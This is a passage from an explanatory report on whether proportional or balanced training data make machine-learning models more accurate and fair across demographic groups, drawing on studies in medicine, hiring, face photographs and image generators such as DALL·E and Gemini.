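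The theorem also guarantees only that a group's share matters little when separation is small, not that it matters a lot when separation is large. With ε at 0.5, the limit is at least 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. The claim that separation predicts sensitivity therefore depends on the experiments, which support it. More separated groups generally had steeper slopes, including when the researchers trained whole networks from scratch, although the correlations then ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Training from scratch also made some effects up to ten times as large, so the last-layer experiments probably understate how much allocation can matter.

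Separation is hard to measure for the groups that most need attention, because estimates from small samples tend to be too high. The smallest group in the skin data had only 60 images. There is also little evidence that separation *causes* sensitivity. When Alloula and colleagues penalised separation during training, it fell by about 13% and the average slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00, but sensitivity was already low.

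The most practical test used two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. The models' representations differed most between X-rays taken from different views or with different procedures, followed by X-rays of patients of different ages, ethnic groups and sexes. Balancing the retraining data by view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race did little. A hospital retraining such a model might therefore improve accuracy more by adding a missing type of X-ray than by including equal numbers of men and women.

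That does not refute Larrazabal and colleagues, because these models had already seen many patients of both sexes before the retraining. Comparing white patients with everyone else could also hide a shortage of data on one ethnic group. Alloula and colleagues warn that organisations could misuse their findings to avoid collecting data on marginalised groups.

### Balancing groups and labels together

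Balancing has worked better when it also removes an association between group and label. In the CelebA photographs, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a network can predict hair colour partly from a person's sex. It will then tend to fail to identify blond men as blond.

Idrissi and colleagues removed such shortcuts by discarding records until every combination of group and label was the same size. On four data sets, this raised accuracy for the worst-off combination from 73.5% to 78.8% on average. The gain was 10.5 points for identifying toxic comments but only 1.3 for judging whether one sentence contradicts another. Because these models improved with far less data, accuracy for a group cannot depend only on the number of records about it. The result is also consistent with the small effects that Alloula and colleagues often found, because they varied groups' shares without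 equalising the labels within them.

### Records from other sources

When a developer must get more records about a group from elsewhere, the effect on accuracy depends heavily on the source. For each of the 12 hospitals in their intensive-care study, Tan and colleagues trained models on 1,000 of its own patients, added 1,000 from another hospital, and tested the models on 400 patients from the original hospital. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the best, median and worst source for each group.

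| Patients | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

Neither a rise in the group's share nor the number of its members in the new source reliably predicted whether adding that source would help. Even choosing hospitals whose patients from the group resembled those at the target hospital made no significant difference. Adding more records from the target hospital itself generally helped, although some groups still lost accuracy.

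These results are a reason not to assume that any extra data will help, but they are not strong evidence that a group's share is irrelevant. At one hospital, only 41 of 2,762 patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about six of them, and a single patient could change the group's measured accuracy by 17 points. Averaging over several test sets reduces this noise but does not remove it. Some of the difference between the best and worst sources must also be due to chance.

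A second set of records, from a hospital in Boston, has a similar problem. Adding emergency patients to the urgent-care data lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, but there were only 17 Black urgent-care patients in total, so the drop amounts to less than one patient.

Tan and colleagues found one useful sign, which they call *mean discrepancy*. This is the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will have an outcome and the share that actually has it. If a model predicts that 15% of a group will die in hospital and 5% do, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Data sources that reduced this discrepancy for a minority group tended to improve the model's accuracy for that group. But to use this method, a developer needs to know the outcomes of enough of the group's patients at the target hospital, and a shortage of such patients may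 be why the developer was looking for more data.

A large source can also make a model worse if its labels are unusual. In Rolf and colleagues' skin data, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all showing harmless lesions. Leaving that study out raised the model's AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

### When extra data should help

Extra records from a group should help most when the group has very few and features predict the outcome differently in that group. This applies to the older employees whose credentials differ from those of their younger colleagues. It also applies to people whose real names are longer than most, because a model cannot learn from short names which long ones are real. If features predict the outcome the same way in every group, extra records from any group may help nearly as much.

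A developer can often check this before paying for new data, for example by training the model several times, using more of the group's existing records each time, and testing it on group members whose records were left out of training. If the error is still falling when all the available records are in use, more of the same kind will probably reduce it further. If the error has levelled off well above the error for other groups, better features, more reliable labels or a different model are more likely to help. With only a few dozen records, the test will be too noisy to trust, but the case for collecting more is also strongest then.

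The new records should come from the place where the developer will use the model, or from somewhere that measures people and records outcomes the same way. The developer has no reason to stop at the group's proportional share, or at equal numbers, if the model is still improving for that group and not getting much worse for others.

All of this assumes the labels are right. If the same biased managers write the new reviews, a model's measured accuracy for disabled employees may rise, but it will be no better at identifying which of them are good at their jobs.

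## Whether proportional data make outcomes more equal

Better data about a group will improve its outcomes only if more accurate predictions are also more favourable, and often they aren't. The employer with 800 records from group A and 200 from group B has exactly proportional data if B makes up 20% of applicants. Half of A's records and 30% of B's have favourable labels, so a model that predicts the labels perfectly selects 50% of A and 30% of B, a ratio of 0.6. If managers marked members of B down unfairly, the model's predictions will repeat that unfairness.

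An inaccurate model might lead to a higher or lower selection rate for B than this. If it gives all of B's members the group's average score, an employer with a high threshold takes nobody from B and one with a low threshold takes everybody. As the model learns more about B, the group's selection rate moves towards 30% in both cases, so the first employer takes more people from B and the second takes fewer.

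More accurate prediction therefore tends to bring the ratio of the groups' selection rates closer to the ratio of their recorded base rates. For the classifier that Besse and colleagues trained on the Adult census data, perfect accuracy would raise the ratio of women's to men's selection rates only from about 0.25 to 0.36.

Inaccurate predictions are more likely to harm a group in medicine than in hiring. Errors in either direction usually hurt a patient, whereas a job applicant may be glad to be overrated. But scarce data may not be the only cause of the errors. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) found that programs for detecting depression from tweets worked less well for underrepresented groups, and that the groups' shares of the data did not fully explain this.

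### Changing the pass rates in hiring data

Hickman and colleagues tested whether more equal training data lead to more equal selections. They used records of 2,501 people who had applied for jobs at an American service company. The company had passed 60% of white applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants to the next stage, so the ratio to the white rate was 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants.

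The features came from a questionnaire with 16 scales, on traits such as sociability and work ethic, and from transcripts of five recorded interview answers. The researchers combined 11 training procedures with 14 ways of turning this material into numbers. They trained each of the 154 combinations on the original data and on 20 altered versions. They did this three times, holding back a different third of the applicants for testing each time, which produced 9,702 models.

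In the altered versions, the ratio of Black and Hispanic pass rates to the white pass rate was 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4. To reach 0.6, the researchers removed some successful Black and Hispanic applicants. To reach the higher values, they added copies of successful ones or synthetic examples made with SMOTE. At a ratio of 1.4, 84% of the minority records must be successful. For every 100 Hispanic applicants, 37 had passed and 63 had failed, so the data would need about 331 successful records to go with the 63 failures. With copying alone, each successful Hispanic applicant would appear about nine times.

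The researchers then selected the highest-scoring half of the test applicants. The table shows the average results. Each ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of white applicants.

| Features | Ratio in training data | Black ratio | Hispanic ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.6 | 0.689 | 0.737 | 56.4% |
| Questionnaire | 1.0 | 0.745 | 0.771 | 56.0% |
| Questionnaire | 1.4 | 0.844 | 0.849 | 54.4% |
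| Interview | 0.6 | 0.858 | 0.787 | 63.0% |
| Interview | 1.0 | 0.884 | 0.795 | 62.7% |
| Interview | 1.4 | 0.928 | 0.831 | 61.1% |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.785 | 0.726 | 63.1% |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.825 | 0.747 | 62.8% |
| Both | 1.4 | 0.844 | 0.793 | 61.3% |

The ratio in the training data rose by 0.8, and the models' ratios rose by between 0.04 and 0.16. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

An employer would probably choose the most accurate model, which used both kinds of feature. Trained on the original data, it was right 70.6% of the time, with ratios of 0.72 for Black applicants and 0.61 for Hispanic applicants. Training it on data with equal pass rates raised the ratios to 0.75 and 0.65 and lowered accuracy to 69.3%. When minority applicants in the training data passed 1.4 times as often as white applicants, the model's ratio for all non-white applicants together rose from 0.69 to 0.79,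 still below four-fifths, and its accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The ratio for the best model that used only interviews rose almost as much, and its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

In half of the altered versions, the researchers also equalised the numbers of white, Black and Hispanic applicants. This typically raised the models' ratios by about 0.01, and sometimes not at all. Synthetic examples worked about as well as copies.

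The result about group sizes is weaker evidence against proportional representation than it may seem. Black applicants were already 28% of the sample and Hispanic applicants 19%, so neither group was scarce. Hickman and colleagues also point out that they had already enlarged both groups by copying successful applicants before they equalised the group sizes. The copies added no new people. An employer that has hardly ever hired from a group can't learn much from this experiment about whether to collect more records.

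"Accuracy" here means agreement with the company's earlier decisions. A model that rejected every applicant would have been 50.6% accurate. The data do not show how anyone performed at work. If the company had underrated minority applicants, some of the drop in accuracy came from correcting its mistakes.

### Why the effect was small

The models did not take race as an input, which probably explains most of the result. Suppose a company passes every applicant who gives a polished interview and rejects the rest, and that 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants give one. Duplicating the records of successful Black applicants until 60% of the Black records are favourable only adds more examples of polished interviews, so the model learns the same rule as before. If next year's applicants give polished interviews at the same rates, the model will pass 60% of the white applicants and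 45% of the Black applicants, and the ratio of Black to white pass rates will still be 0.75.

Copying changes the rule only if the successful Black applicants differ from the successful white ones in some feature. The model may then give more weight to that feature, but it does so for applicants of every race, which limits how far the gap can close.

When minority applicants pass more often than white ones in the training data, a model can also improve its predictions by using signs of race that are irrelevant to the job, much as the blind method in Lipton and colleagues' experiment used hair length. These signs improve predictions more when the model's other features predict little, which may be why the questionnaire models, which were the least accurate, changed the most. Hickman and colleagues expect that more accurate models would change less.

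Barach met a similar limit when correcting decisions instead of data. The method finds decisions that would change if the person's protected attributes and their close proxies were those of the favoured group. Correcting them raised the ratio substantially but not to the legal benchmark, because the features Barach counted as merit, such as education and working hours in the census data, were also correlated with the protected attributes.

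### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Changing a group's share of the data also doesn't fix a label that measures the wrong thing. The program described earlier, which chose American patients for extra care, predicted their costs as a substitute for how ill they would be. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in a 2019 paper in *Science*, which Stoyanovich reprints in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*. They had the program's inputs, its predictions and the outcomes for 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients.

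The program predicted costs about equally well for the two groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less. At the score where the program enrolled people automatically, Black patients therefore had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. More records of Black patients would only have added evidence that their care cost less.

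Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients and the same features, excluding race, but with a different label for each model. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
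| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, although each group's share of the training data stayed the same. The model trained on illness was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding those with high costs. The illness label may still understate what Black patients need, since people who see doctors less often may have unrecorded illnesses.

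The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Human review had corrected much less. Doctors made the final decisions about many patients, and 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing the patients the illness model predicted to be sickest would have made it 26.9%.

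### What balancing can leave behind or create

A developer might go further and balance the labels as well as the groups, so that every label is equally common among men and women. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, did this with two collections of photographs, one labelled with objects and the other with activities such as cooking. They trained a model on each collection to predict the labels. They then trained a second program to guess the sex of the person pictured, first from the correct labels and then from the model's outputs. The pictures showed equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time.

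In the activity pictures, balancing reduced the accuracy of guesses based on the labels from 68% to 54%, but the accuracy of guesses based on the model's outputs hardly changed, falling from 77% to 75%. In the object pictures, accuracy fell from 68% to 53% for guesses based on the labels and from 70% to 63% for guesses based on the outputs. Balancing removed 40% of the activity pictures and 73% of the object pictures, and models trained on the rest were less accurate.

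Wang and colleagues suggest that balanced data can still produce unequal results because pictures contain cues that nobody has labelled and that developers therefore cannot balance. Suppose children often appear in pictures of cooking. A model may learn to associate children with cooking, even when equal numbers of men and women cook in its training data. If women appear with children more often than men do in the collection as a whole, the model will then label too many women as cooking.

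The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. The guessing program saw the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no versions of the correct labels, which carry less information. A model can also reveal someone's sex without disadvantaging them. But the same mechanism could easily operate in hiring, where a company might equalise men's and women's reviews but overlook, for instance, a link between reviews and part-time work.

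Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, work out how the success of balancing groups and labels together depends on what causes what in the data. In the favourable case, the label causes the features that should predict it, and the group affects only other features. They simulated this case with images of handwritten digits. The model had to tell small numbers from large ones, and a strip of red or blue noise stood in for the group. When colour and number size were strongly linked in the training data, the model classified only 38% of images correctly in the combination of colour and number size where it did worst. Balancing raised this to 84%.

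The same method failed after each of two changes to the pictures. In one, the researchers added a green cross whose position was also linked to the label, but balanced only the colour. Accuracy for the worst-served combination was 56%, close to guessing. In the other, the colour of the noise depended on both the group and the label, so a single feature mixed the two. The model was wrong about almost everyone in the worst-served combination.

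Balancing causes another problem when the features cause the label, as skill causes a good review. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 employees, half of them skilled. Managers who favour A give good reviews to all 50 of its skilled members and 20 of its unskilled ones, but to only 30 skilled members of B and no unskilled ones. Reweighing makes good reviews equally common in both groups, but it also has the other effects shown in the table.

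| | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reviews | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Skilled | 50% | 50% | 36% | 64% |
| Good reviews among the skilled | 100% | 60% | 100% | 78% |
| Good reviews among the unskilled | 40% | 0% | 22% | 0% |

The weighted data still favour A among equally skilled people, so a model that can tell the groups apart may learn to favour A too. The weights also create a new link between skill and group. If the developer tries to remove everything that reveals a person's group, they will also remove some information about skill. Schrouff and colleagues found this kind of interference when predicting whether readers would find Amazon reviews helpful. Removing traces of an artificial group from the model's predictions worked better on the original data than on the balanced data.

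Real data sets can combine several of these problems. When Schrouff and colleagues balanced the celebrity photographs in CelebA by sex and hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served combination rose from 31% to 67%, still 17 points below the overall accuracy of 84%. They suspect that other attributes linked to hair colour caused the remaining gap. They advise drawing up a causal account of the task before balancing the data, which is sensible but hard to follow, since few employers could say with confidence what caused their managers' ratings.

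### Where balancing has helped

Some of the best results for balancing come from FairBalance, the method by which Yu and colleagues give favourable labels half of each group's weight. Under certain conditions, a model's average score in a group matches the group's weighted share of favourable labels. If *x* is the average score of a group's qualified members and *y* that of its unqualified members, then

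½*x* + ½*y* = ½

and *x* + *y* = 1 in every group. This doesn't guarantee equalised odds, because one group could have averages of 0.8 and 0.2 while another has 0.6 and 0.4. But it rules out a model that is more generous to one group's qualified and unqualified members alike.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on eight data sets, dividing people by two protected attributes at once where they could. They measured the gap between groups by adding each group's true positive rate to its false positive rate and taking half the largest difference.

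| | Adult: gap | Adult: accuracy | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.14 | 85% | 0.31 | 67% |
| FairBalance | 0.03 | 81% | 0.05 | 66% |
| FairBalance with equal group sizes | 0.05 | 81% | 0.07 | 66% |

The largest gap in true positive rates alone also fell, from 0.19 to 0.08 on Adult and from 0.23 to 0.07 on COMPAS. Equalising the groups' sizes as well did not improve the results on either data set. This agrees with the hiring experiment, in which the labels within each group mattered more than the group's size.

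However, closing these gaps in error rates does not generally equalise selection rates when base rates differ. The models also use attributes such as sex and race as inputs, which an American employer probably could not do.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this at a much larger scale, training more than 150 CLIP models, most of them on a billion captioned pictures. One of the two kinds of bias they looked for was a general tilt towards men, which they measured by having the models choose between "man" and "woman" for pictures that mostly showed no people. Training on more of the original data did not reduce this tilt, but balancing the data did. Balanced data had a strong effect even when used only in the last tenth of training.

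Associations between sex and occupation were harder to remove. They weakened gradually the longer a model trained on balanced data, and it made little difference whether those data came first or last. The researchers also showed a newer type of model a randomly chosen man and woman and asked which was, say, the nurse. For the most stereotyped occupation on one set of faces, the model trained on the original data picked one sex over the other by 69% to 31%, and the model trained on balanced data did so by 65% to 35%. On two other sets of pictures, balancing reduced the difference between the two percentages by 12% and 28%. Balancing did not make the CLIP models noticeably worse at telling men from women, so an inability to recognize sex does not explain their improvement. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is useful but insufficient, and recommend combining it with changes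 to the training procedure or the finished model.

### Who appears in generated images

For an image generator, the outcome is who appears in its pictures, and training data affect this quite directly. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes an unintended effect of filtering training data. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2, the company filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the data. It tested the filters by training two copies of an earlier model, one on the filtered data and one on everything. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men.

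The filters had removed more pictures of women. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filters might themselves be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives similar reasons for a later model. If the two words had been equally common, these reductions would have lowered the share of "woman" in their combined uses from 50% to 48%, a small shift compared with the change in the pictures of chief executives. But the word counts cover all captions, and the filters may have affected pictures of women in business much more.

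OpenAI responded by weighting the remaining pictures. It trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection. A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection was four times as likely to come from there as from the filtered one, so it got a weight of 4. The weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" to about 1% and made the model's pictures much more like those of the unfiltered model. The reweighted model still showed more male than female chief executives, because the weights aimed to match the original data, whatever its proportions.

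OpenAI later adopted a different target for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or sex, such as "firefighter". It changed how the system handled these prompts rather than the training data. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were then 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This result measures variety, and does not show whether the people pictured matched any particular population.

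A target that suits one prompt can fail for another. In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Google stopped the app from generating people within about three weeks of launching the feature. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the app's responses had "shown bias".

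Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the app to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The tuning caused the error, so the episode is not evidence about proportional training data itself. But anyone who balances training data for an image generator also has to choose which proportions to aim for. For "a doctor", the target could be equal numbers of men and women, the mix among doctors in the user's country, or the mix in pictures on the web. For a soldier in a particular army in 1943, the target should be the mix of people who served in that army, so no single set of proportions in the training data can be right for both requests.
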